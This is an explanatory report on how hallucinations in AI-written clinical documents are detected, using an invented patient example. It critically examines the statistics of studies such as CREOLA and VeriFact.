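# Checking AI-written clinical text against the patient's record: how hallucinations are detected and removed

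## What it means to check clinical text against its source

Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write new text, can draft many of the documents that clinicians otherwise write, such as hospital stay summaries, visit notes and letters for patients to take home. Each draft has a source, the text or data it must agree with. Sometimes a draft contains a hallucination, a statement that the source does not support because the model invented it or reversed a fact. A draft without hallucinations is faithful to its source. The next doctor to treat the patient may know the case only from the summary, so even a small error can affect later care.

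*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" more broadly, for any misleading medical content from a model. Mentioning a nonexistent drug or relying on an obsolete guideline therefore counts even when no patient's record is involved. Checking a draft against a source needs only the narrower sense, which concerns whether the two texts agree.

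### Three tasks and their sources

A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital, and its source is the patient's record. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a tool that drafted these summaries every morning for the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit, over ten weeks in 2025. In feedback on 100 drafts, the physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The physicians probably counted only outright inventions as hallucinations. An inaccuracy that conflicts with the record is also a hallucination in the sense above, so the comparable figure could be anywhere from 2% to 22%.

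A summariser often takes in much less than the whole record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' comments on a tool that ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and output combined. One physician complained that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes. That summary can fairly be checked only against those two notes, since the model never received the rest. The comments on 147 summaries included five reports of hallucinated or erroneous information. In one, the summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate when a cardiology note had graded it as severe.

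An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review. The source for this note is the conversation, which in practice means its transcript. According to the US Government Accountability Office's briefing *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), some of these tools may not store recordings or transcripts, which leaves a hospital little to check its notes against in a later audit. A transcript can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues reproduce a case in which a speaker described a past viral illness and the automatic transcript added a drug that does not exist, "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". If a visit note listed this drug, checking it against the transcript would not reveal the error.

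When a model rewrites a clinician's note for the patient, the original note is the source. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, to rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in plain language, then compared each version with its original. The model changed the entry "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient does not express any suicidal thoughts. To a psychiatrist, suicidality covers intentions and behaviour as well as thoughts, so the new sentence rules out less than the original. The rewritten notes were also 39% longer on average. Some of the added text is explanation, but any addition could introduce something the source doesn't support.

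### An invented example

Suppose a doctor writes this note:

> Mr Hale, aged 71, has had fever and a cough for two days. A chest X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe. He has no known allergy to penicillin. He has started amoxicillin 500 mg by mouth three times a day.

A model turns it into this draft:

> Mr Hale had been feverish and coughing for two days. He has a known allergy to penicillin. He stopped smoking ten years ago. He has pneumonia.

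Each sentence of the draft is a claim, a short statement that a reader can check on its own.

| Claim in the draft | What the note contains | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Feverish and coughing for two days | "fever and a cough for two days" | Supported |
| Known allergy to penicillin | "no known allergy to penicillin" | Contradicted |
| Stopped smoking ten years ago | Nothing about smoking | Not mentioned |
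| Has pneumonia | Fever, cough, consolidation, an antibiotic | Reasonable clinical inference |

The allergy claim is the dangerous one, because amoxicillin is a penicillin and a colleague who believed the draft might stop a treatment that Mr Hale needs.

The pneumonia claim is harder to classify. The word does not occur in the note, but consolidation means that fluid or pus has replaced the air in part of the lung, and with fever, a cough and an antibiotic, most clinicians would write "pneumonia". Papers disagree on whether a checker should accept it. *AgenticSum* (2026) forbids plausible inference in its instructions for marking hallucinations, while *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) does not count medical inference as fabrication. But inferences that look just as safe can be wrong. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary said that the dose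 of a diabetes drug was raised because the patient's diabetes control was worsening. In the simulated record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not been done yet.

A claim can also be only partly supported. If the draft had contained "amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day for a week", the drug and dose would match the note but the duration would not. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) labels both partly supported statements and contradictions "Not Supported", and uses "Not Addressed" for statements the record does not mention. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) labels partial support separately but counts it as unfaithful. Two studies can therefore correctly report different numbers for the same drafts.

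### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose the doctor typed "right" by mistake, and the consolidation is in the left lung. A draft that repeats "right lower lobe" is faithful to the note but false about Mr Hale. Suppose also that he did give up smoking ten years ago. That claim is then true but still unsupported, because nothing in the note indicates it.

A check against the source can test only whether the text is faithful to the record. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own system, which treats whatever the record contains as true. Records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that staff have copied forward. When a clinician corrects an error in a new note, the error can remain in older notes, where the checker may still find it and count it as support.

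The best-known measurement of how often unsupported statements are true comes from news rather than medicine. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. Mr Hale's allergy would be intrinsic and his smoking extrinsic. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That rate may not hold for hospital summaries written by today's models, but it explains why a missing source is a reason to suspect a statement, even though it doesn't prove the statement false.

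The annotators also found hallucinations in 76.9% of the summaries written by the BBC's own journalists. Maynez and colleagues presume that these hallucinations are true, because a journalist knows things that are not in the article. A doctor may likewise add to a summary something the patient mentioned at the bedside, and a checker that has access only to the record will mark the addition as unsupported.

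### Shared words and entailment

Since the early 2000s, researchers have mostly scored machine summaries by counting the words each summary shares with a human-written reference text. The usual scores are called ROUGE. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) defines ROUGE-1 as the number of words the two texts share, divided by the number of words in the reference. ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between.

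Mr Hale's note, used here as the reference, has 40 words, counting "X-ray" as one. Suppose a copy differs by a single word, so that the third sentence reads "He has a known allergy to penicillin." The copy still shares 39 of the 40 words, so its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores are both 0.975. Its ROUGE-2 score is 0.95, because 37 of the 39 word pairs match. Changing the dose from 500 mg to 50 mg instead would lower each score by the same small amount.

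The note can also be reworded without changing its facts: "A man of 71 presented after 48 hours of pyrexia and coughing. Imaging: right lower lobe consolidation. No known penicillin allergy. Began oral amoxicillin 500 mg thrice daily." Only 14 of the 40 words remain, and ROUGE-1 drops to 0.35. The copy with the false allergy scores far higher than this harmless paraphrase.

As the arithmetic suggests, similarity scores barely change when defects are planted in realistic notes. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) planted eleven kinds of defect, one at a time, in a public set of 40 reference notes. No similarity score moved by more than 0.037, including one that compares the meanings of words and one that counts shared medical terms. LLM judges, which are language models prompted to look for a given defect, detected the planted defects at a median rate of 0.95.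 Gupta and colleagues work for the scribe vendor Suki AI, and they concede that planted errors are easier to find than the ones clinicians complain about. The similarity scores failed even on these easier errors. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) also found that standard text scores for spine MRI reports routinely failed to penalise a finding placed at the wrong vertebra.

The reference text may also be flawed. Clinicians who reviewed the 40 notes that Gupta and colleagues used found hallucinations in 32 of them. A draft scored against such a note can lose points for leaving out a hallucinated detail.

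Textual entailment tests whether a reader who accepts the source (the premise) would have to accept the claim (the hypothesis). The answer is entailment if so, contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral if the source leaves the matter open. A negation, which ROUGE counted as one word in forty, determines the answer here.

Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, turn these answers into a score for a whole draft. With *A* as the set of claims in the draft, and I(*a*) equal to 1 if the source entails claim *a* and 0 otherwise, the violation score is

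$$M_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\bigl(1 - I(a)\bigr)$$

which is just the share of claims that the source does not entail. For Mr Hale's draft, the fever claim passes and the allergy and smoking claims fail. If the classifier accepts pneumonia as entailed, the score is 2/4, or 0.50. If it calls pneumonia neutral, the score is 0.75. The treatment of one ordinary inference moves the result by half its value.

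Entailment is a better measure of faithfulness than ROUGE, but it is still imperfect. Maynez and colleagues measured how well automatic scores correlated with human judgements of faithfulness, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking. All the correlations were fairly weak. The ROUGE scores reached between 0.16 and 0.20, and entailment had the highest, at 0.43. They also noticed that a draft that copies one sentence from the source always passes an entailment check, however much it omits.

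Ayadi and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that quirks in clinical training data inflate the classifiers' apparent accuracy, and that their performance drops when the type of clinical text changes. Wording affects newer scorers too. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that scores from all six of the automatic factuality measures it covers shifted to some degree when a summary was rephrased without changing its meaning.

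### The general procedure

Most systems that check clinical drafts follow roughly the same steps. They split the draft into claims, search the source for passages relevant to each claim, and compare the claim with those passages. The last step is to decide what to do with the claim.

Splitting matters because one sentence can hold several facts. "Mr Hale, who has a penicillin allergy, started amoxicillin 500 mg" contains a false statement and a true one, so a single verdict on the sentence would be wrong about one of them. But if the text is split too finely, a piece such as "He started it on Tuesday" can't be checked because nothing in it identifies "it".

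A checker can read all of a four-sentence note every time, but it has to search a long hospital record for the relevant passages. If the only line about smoking is in a nurse's note from 2019 and the search misses it, the checker will label a claim that the record supports as "not mentioned", and a retrieval failure will look like a hallucination.

A clinician, an entailment classifier or an LLM judge can compare the text with its source. The choice determines the cost, the speed and how much medical knowledge goes into the verdict. The comparison requires some medical knowledge, such as that "pyrexia" means fever.

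The final step is to pass, delete, rewrite or flag each claim. In Mr Hale's draft, the fever claim can pass and the smoking claim can be deleted, though deletion will sometimes remove a true fact. It is better to rewrite the allergy claim from the source, because deleting it would leave the draft with no information on allergies. The pneumonia claim is a good candidate to be flagged for the clinician to check. Some systems repeat detection and revision. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), a detector identifies unsupported content, such as "leg ultrasound negative" where the source has no such finding, the model revises the summary, and the detector runs again. None of this catches omissions, because only claims that appear in the draft are checked.

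The procedure comes from general research on summaries. Kim and colleagues recount that Falke and colleagues used entailment to rank candidate summaries in 2019, and that a 2020 method called QAGS generated questions from a summary and compared the summary's answers with the source's. In 2023, FActScore broke texts into "atomic facts" and tested each one separately, an approach that most clinical checkers have adopted.

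### Measuring a checker

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 claims, of which 10 are flawed. A checker flags 8 of the flawed claims and 9 of the 90 sound ones.

- The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of flawed items that the checker flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 8 of 17, or 47%.

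Precision depends on how common errors are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 claims and only 20 are flawed, it will flag 16 of the flawed claims and 98 sound ones. Precision falls to 14%, meaning about six in seven alarms are false, even though the checker's error rates have not changed. A clinician who meets that many false alarms may well stop reading them.

A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. When Gupta and colleagues asked their judges one broad question about text in the wrong section of a note, the judges caught every planted defect but also flagged 70% of the notes without planted defects. Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, was therefore 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30. Narrower questions, each about one pair of sections, raised it to 0.72.

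Many checkers give each claim a suspicion score and let the user choose the threshold for flagging. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a checker's performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen flawed claim scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. If two flawed claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the flawed claim scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A good AUC does not guarantee that any particular threshold is good enough for use on a ward.

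All of these figures depend on earlier labels of which claims are flawed. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, another language model supplied those labels, so the AUC measures agreement with an AI judge. When clinicians supply the labels, it matters how much they agree with one another.

The percentage of claims on which two reviewers agree overstates their reliability, because some of that agreement happens by chance. Suppose two clinicians each label 90 of 100 claims as supported, and they give the same label to 88. If both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would still match on about 82 claims on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for chance, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, which here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and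 1 means perfect agreement.

Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently and can give very different results. Gwet's AC1, which holds up better when one label dominates, is 0.85 on the same 100 claims. There is also no settled view of how much agreement is enough. Kahl and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 between their two reviewers and call it substantial. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues report 0.64 on a related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, and note that it is below the usual threshold of 0.67.

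High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about which claims are unsupported. In the study by Chung and colleagues, three clinicians labelled each claim, and on claims from AI-written summaries they agreed 88.5% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.88. On the claims that at least one of them had marked "Not Supported", they agreed 34% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.09, which is barely above chance. Part of that drop occurs because this subset excludes every claim that all three marked as supported, but the low agreement still matters because these are the claims a checker is meant to catch.

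## Counting hallucinations by hand: the CREOLA study

Published hallucination rates for AI-written medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies. The lowest figure matches the main result of *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). They recruited 50 doctors to compare 450 visit notes, containing 12,999 sentences, with consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. The doctors used an annotation platform called CREOLA, short for Clinical Review of LLMs and AI.

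CREOLA belongs to Tortus AI, a London company that sells an AI scribe. All seven authors worked for Tortus, and one was its chief executive. The paper discloses these jobs but declares no competing interests. Two authors reviewed all the annotations and scored the harm that errors might cause. The company therefore had an interest in a low count and made the final decisions on the labels, though this doesn't show that the count is wrong.

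### How the doctors labelled a note

The transcripts came mostly from PriMock, a public set of mock primary care consultations. For each note, two doctors worked through the same steps:

1. They read every sentence of the note and looked for evidence of it in the transcript. A sentence without evidence was a hallucination.
2. They read every sentence of the transcript. If it was clinically relevant and the note lacked it, it was an omission.
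3. They marked an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when nobody corrected it, and otherwise as minor.
4. Where the two doctors differed, a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience decided.

The platform highlighted the closest matching sentences in the other document so the doctors didn't have to search for them. The doctors had to pass a questionnaire on the method before starting, and Tortus paid them £5 a note. That was low pay for the careful reading required, since the average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript 110. Any hallucination that both doctors missed would make the published rate too low. The main text doesn't give the rate at which the two doctors agreed, so it is hard to tell how many borderline sentences the senior clinicians had to settle.

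### What they found

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 (1.47%) of the note sentences and judged 84 of them major. Asgari and colleagues sort the hallucinations into four types, which Mr Hale's case can illustrate.

| Type | Meaning | Invented example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Information with no evidence in the transcript | He stopped smoking ten years ago | 82 |
| Negation | Reversal of a clinically relevant fact | His penicillin allergy | 56 |
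| Contextual | Mixing of unrelated topics | Amoxicillin listed as treatment for an old knee injury | 33 |
| Causality | A cause that nobody stated | Smoking caused his pneumonia | 20 |

Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most worrying type of hallucination. A reader who wasn't at the consultation may be unable to tell which of two conflicting statements in a note is true.

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that covers treatment, tests and follow-up. The published figure is 21%, which fits the counts only as a share of all 191 hallucinations. That makes about 40 in the plan, nearly half of the 84 major ones. Errors there are risky because a colleague may act directly on the plan.

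Omissions affected 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. This is hard to compare with the 1.47% rate for hallucinations, because the denominator includes greetings, repetition and small talk that no note should contain. Counts per note are more useful, and the average note had 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44%, against 17% of omissions), but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 hallucinations. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem.

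### Which changes helped

The 450 notes came from 18 experiments with 25 notes each. Every experiment that used a model used the same June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the comparisons are between prompts and procedures.

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: first structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: revised structured prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
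| 5: list of facts first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| 6: first prompt for labelled fields | at most 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11: revised prompt for labelled fields | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death" and an instruction to add nothing that was not in the transcript. Experiment 8 kept the instruction but dropped the warning. Its prompt also had a more detailed template and instructions to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, and to enter "unknown" when the transcript did not give a problem's status. Asgari and colleagues aimed to change one thing at a time, but these two prompts differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which change helped.

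The fall in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 is also weak evidence. If both prompts produced them at the same rate, five major hallucinations would still split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5% of the time. In promotional pages about the paper, Tortus describes this result as a "75% reduction in major hallucinations". The drop in omissions is much harder to attribute to chance.

In Experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11, the prompt specified output in labelled fields that a record system can read. Over these experiments, the prompt gained a list of style rules and a restriction to four headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0, while total hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a major omission in as many as one note in nine.

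In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of short facts from the transcript and then wrote the note. Compared with Experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29. A fact that loses its context in the first step may be easy to misuse in the second, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Many checkers also split text into small facts, but they split the finished draft, so this result isn't direct evidence against them.

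In Experiment 17, members of Tortus's clinical team wrote the notes. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. The paper's claim to have reduced major errors below human rates relies instead on a 2022 study by another team, which found 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note. Experiment 17 is a better comparison because different annotators may disagree on whether something is an error or an acceptable paraphrase. Asgari and colleagues also picked their two best configurations after seeing the scores, so those scores probably make the configurations look somewhat better than they are.

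The headline rate of 1.47% is an average that includes the failed Experiment 5, the clinicians' own notes and an experiment in which the model tried to repair notes with known errors. If Experiment 5's notes were of average length, the rate without them would be about 1.1%.

### From sentences to notes

A clinician signs a whole note, so the share of notes with at least one hallucination matters more on a ward than the share of sentences. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others, the share of notes with *n* sentences that contain at least one is

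$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^n$$

This is 31% for a 25-sentence note and 35% for CREOLA's average of 29 sentences. The 31% happens to be close to the 31.3% note rate in a 2026 audit of three AI scribes.

However, the hallucinations were not spread independently across the notes. Experiment 5 produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes, so at least 29 of them shared a note with another. Allowing for this cluster lowers the expected share of notes with at least one hallucination from 35% to about 31%, and any further clustering would lower it again. Major hallucinations affected at most 84 of the 450 notes, or 19%.

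A study from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported hallucination rates that sound far worse. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarise the clinician's note from each of 100 random emergency visits. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the note and found hallucinations in 42% of the GPT-4 summaries and 64% of the GPT-3.5 ones.

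This GPT-4 was also a June 2023 version, so a better model cannot explain the nearly thirtyfold gap between 42% and 1.47%. Most of the gap comes from counting by summary rather than by sentence. The reviewers' comments on the GPT-4 summaries list 48 hallucinations, or 0.48 per summary, against CREOLA's 0.42 per note. The UCSF summaries were shorter, at a median of 235 words. If that is about 15 sentences, the sentence rate would be roughly 3%, about twice CREOLA's.

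The definitions differ too. Williams and colleagues counted a statement as a hallucination only if the correct value was absent from the note. They called contradictions "inaccuracies" and found them in 10% of summaries, some of which may also be among the 42% with hallucinations. Under the broader definition, which includes contradictions, the rate is between 42% and 52%.

Fifteen of the 48 hallucinations came from how the researchers had prepared the notes. To protect privacy, software had blanked out parts of the text, and GPT-4 filled in the blanks. In the most dangerous case, it wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. A hospital using its own unredacted notes would not have this problem. Many of the other hallucinations were follow-up appointments or advice on when to return, which were often suitable for the patient but absent from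 the note. Excluding these two groups raises the share of summaries with no error of any kind from 33% to 47%.

This mix may also explain why hallucinations look less harmful here than in CREOLA. A senior emergency physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and hallucinations averaged 0.42, omissions 0.67 and inaccuracies 0.70. Routine advice lowers the average for hallucinations, and the category excludes the contradictions that Asgari and colleagues found most worrying.

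### A rate from an automatic detector

A 2026 preprint from the Mount Sinai health system in New York, by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, uses a third unit, the small piece of content. It evaluates a summariser that the software company Epic has built into its record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the preprint's main results. An AI detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 pieces and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, which is the 12% in the headline. Summaries averaged about 60 pieces and seven flags, so if the flags were spread at all evenly, nearly every summary had at least one.

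| Study | What the percentage counts | Published rate | Average per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences that doctors labelled | 1.47% | 0.42 |
| Williams and colleagues (GPT-4) | Summaries with at least one hallucination | 42% | 0.48 |
| Mount Sinai preprint, as reported by Yesil Science | Pieces of content that a detector flagged | 11.79% | 7.1 |

The Mount Sinai figure is much higher even per document, but it is the least certain of the three. The researchers validated the detector on five summaries, where it disagreed with physicians on nine of 295 pieces (96.95% agreement). Assuming the same pattern held everywhere, the true rate would be closer to 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and closer to 15% if all nine were misses. Five summaries are too few to show which is more likely.

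The choice of source to check against could matter even more. On average, the summariser used only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Yesil Science does not specify whether the detector compared each summary with those notes or with the whole record, and a statement the notes don't support can have support elsewhere in the record.

The tool was also inconsistent. When it summarised the same case twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. A clinician who has checked one version can't assume that the next will be as accurate. Even so, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

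### What a low error rate means for a checker

Asgari and colleagues call large-scale human annotation "expensive and unsustainable" and propose that AI judges do the first screening and clinicians inspect a sample. Tortus now advertises that CREOLA runs automatically on every note. The published rates come from doctors' annotations, so they don't show how well an automatic version works.

Any automatic checker faces a difficulty when errors are this rare. Suppose it detects 80% of hallucinated sentences and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 sentences with CREOLA's error rate, about 15 are hallucinations, and the checker flags 12 of them. It also flags 49 of the 985 sound sentences. That makes 61 flags, of which about one in five is right. In general, if *p* is the share of flawed sentences, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

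$$\text{precision} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

A thousand sentences make about 35 notes of CREOLA's average length, so a clinician would see nearly two flags per note and about one correct flag every three notes. If the checker detects major and minor hallucinations equally well, only about one flag in twelve points to a major one, and the other eleven still take time to look up.

The share of sentences that a checker flags can also be a poor estimate of the error rate. Here it flags 6.1% of sentences when only 1.47% of all sentences are wrong, so counting every flag as a hallucination would overstate the error rate about fourfold.

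If 11.79% of sentences were flawed, 68% of the same checker's flags would be correct. At CREOLA's hallucination rate, a checker that still detected 80% of hallucinations would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.2% for even half its flags to be correct.

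## Checking each claim against the whole record: VeriFact

The CREOLA doctors compared each note with a single transcript. A hospital summary has a longer source, because nurses, doctors and radiologists all add notes to the record, sometimes over several admissions. VeriFact, a system from Stanford University, automates the comparison. Chung and colleagues described it in a preprint in January 2025, and the journal *NEJM AI* published the study that December. In the preprint they suggest that VeriFact checks text against a record better than the average clinician does. The agreement figures behind this claim are high, but unsupported statements are rare in the AI-written summaries it checked, so the figures are weak evidence of how well VeriFact finds them.

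### From draft to verdict

VeriFact follows the usual steps of splitting, searching and comparing, but it splits the record as well as the draft.

1. It cuts the draft into passages of at most 128 tokens, breaking where the topic changes. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, rewrites each passage as claims with one subject, one predicate and one object. In an alternative version, ordinary software splits the passage into sentences instead.
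2. It splits every note in the record in the same way. Chung and colleagues call the results "facts", and the system stores each one with the date and type of the note it came from.
3. It searches the stored facts for each claim. Dense search turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, so "pyrexia" can find "fever". Sparse search looks for shared words, which helps with drug names and other exact terms.
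4. A reranking model reads the claim alongside each fact that the searches found and scores its relevance. The system keeps the best 5, 10, 25 or 50 facts.
5. Llama, now acting as an LLM judge, reads the claim and the selected facts, chooses Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a reason.

The judge's instructions contain worked examples that show how much inference it may accept. In one, "severe cardiac disease" counts as supported because a scan found that the heart was pumping out only 23% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. By that standard, Mr Hale's pneumonia would probably pass. Another example wrongly describes an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 6.8% as normal, although the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5%. The example's verdict is still right, because 6.8% does not indicate poorly controlled diabetes, but the judge receives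 the wrong explanation with every claim.

### A patient with cholangitis

Chung and colleagues illustrate the system with a 77-year-old man who had acute cholangitis, an infection of the bile ducts. The AI-written summary of his stay has six sentences, which Llama split into 30 claims. VeriFact marked 27 as Supported, two as Not Supported and one as Not Addressed.

One sentence in the summary says the patient received drugs to raise his blood pressure and was intubated (had a breathing tube inserted) because his septic shock was worsening. VeriFact checked the two treatments separately and accepted the claim about the drugs. For the intubation, it retrieved nursing notes recording that staff had intubated the patient for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. The judge marked the claim Not Supported and gave the correct reason. CREOLA's scheme would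 classify the summary's mistake as a causality error. It is easy to miss because the patient did have septic shock and staff did intubate him, but for a different reason.

The other two flags show that the judge can apply the labels inconsistently. They concern the summary's mentions of a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, and of vomiting on arrival. In both cases the judge's reason was that the retrieved facts did not mention the problem, but it labelled the cardiomyopathy Not Supported and the vomiting Not Addressed. Under the study's definitions, both should be Not Addressed.

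The score also depends on whether it counts claims or sentences. The summary is 90% supported by claim, but it would be 67% supported by sentence, because the three flagged claims come from two of its six sentences and a sentence with one unsupported part counts as Not Supported.

### The clinicians' labels

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public set of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had two versions of the brief hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes what happened during the stay. A clinician had written one at the time, and Llama wrote the other from the notes of that admission. Llama first reduced each note to at most four sentences, then merged the results in date order.

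Splitting the summaries produced 13,290 statements, of which 9,108 were claims and 4,182 were sentences. Three clinicians labelled each statement after searching the patient's notes, and the majority label became the reference answer. All three disagreed on 478 statements, and further clinicians settled those labels. The original labelling took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per label. The annotators were all study authors, but they did not know whether a statement came from the AI or the human summary.

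The published version of the dataset is slightly smaller. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports 13,070 statements. It counts a statement repeated within the same document only once, which may explain the difference.

### Comparing VeriFact with a clinician

The table gives VeriFact's best results in the preprint. The last column merges Not Supported and Not Addressed into a single negative label.

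| Statements | Two clinicians agree | VeriFact agrees with the final label | With the negative labels merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| AI-written, claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| Human-written, sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% |
| Human-written, claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% |

Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* reports a slightly higher best result for the published version, 93.2%, compared with at most 88.5% agreement between clinicians.

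However, the first two columns measure different things. The clinicians' figure compares one person with another, and both make mistakes, while VeriFact's figure compares the system with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes. A clinician would also score higher against the majority.

If the three clinicians either all agreed or split two to one on every AI-written claim, pairwise agreement of 88.5% means that they split on about 17% of claims. Each clinician would be outvoted in a third of those splits on average, and so would match the majority on about 94% of claims. That figure is somewhat too high, because each clinician's own vote helps decide the majority. A fair benchmark for VeriFact probably lies between 88.5% and 94%, and its 88.8% is at the bottom of that range. For AI-written sentences, the range is 85% to 92%, and VeriFact's 92.7% is at the top.

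By the same calculation, clinicians score between 73% and 87% on human-written claims. VeriFact scores only 65%, worse than a typical clinician. "Clinician-level" fairly describes its results on AI-written sentences, and perhaps on AI-written claims, but not its results overall.

Chung and colleagues also tried 72 combinations of search settings and reported the best one, using the same labels to choose it and to score it. This probably made little difference to the reported score, since several other combinations scored within a percentage point of the best.

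### Finding the unsupported claims

A more serious problem is that a checker can agree with clinicians nearly all the time without catching any unsupported statements. Most AI-written statements are supported, so a checker that passes everything will usually be right.

The agreement figures can be used to estimate how common supported claims are. Gwet's AC1 subtracts the agreement expected by chance, *C*, from the observed agreement *A*:

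$$\text{AC1} = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Here *q* is the number of possible labels and π*ₖ* is the share of labels of type *k*. For AI-written claims, the clinicians' agreement was 0.885 and their AC1 was 0.88. Allowing for rounding, *C* can be at most about 0.08, which requires more than 90% of the labels to be Supported. If the final labels have a similar mix, a program that marked every claim as Supported would score over 90%, higher than VeriFact's 88.8%.

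This doesn't make VeriFact worse than no checker, because the program that passes everything would never find an error. It does mean that overall agreement is the wrong measure. A more useful one is F1, which combines the detection rate *d* and the precision *p* as 2*dp*/(*d* + *p*) and is high only when both are high. With the negative labels merged, F1 for the flags follows from the published figures:

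$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{1 - A}{2(1 - \pi)}$$

In this formula, *A* is VeriFact's agreement with the final labels, and π is the share of Supported labels, averaged over VeriFact and the clinicians. For AI-written claims, *A* is 0.893 and AC1 is again 0.88, so π is at least 0.92. F1 is therefore at most about 0.34, so detection and precision can't both exceed 34%. If VeriFact found 80% of the unsupported claims, only about one in five of its flags would be right.

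For human-written claims, the same formula gives an F1 of about 0.71, even though overall agreement is ten points lower. Roughly a third of these claims lack support in the record, a much higher share, so a flag from VeriFact is much more likely to be correct.

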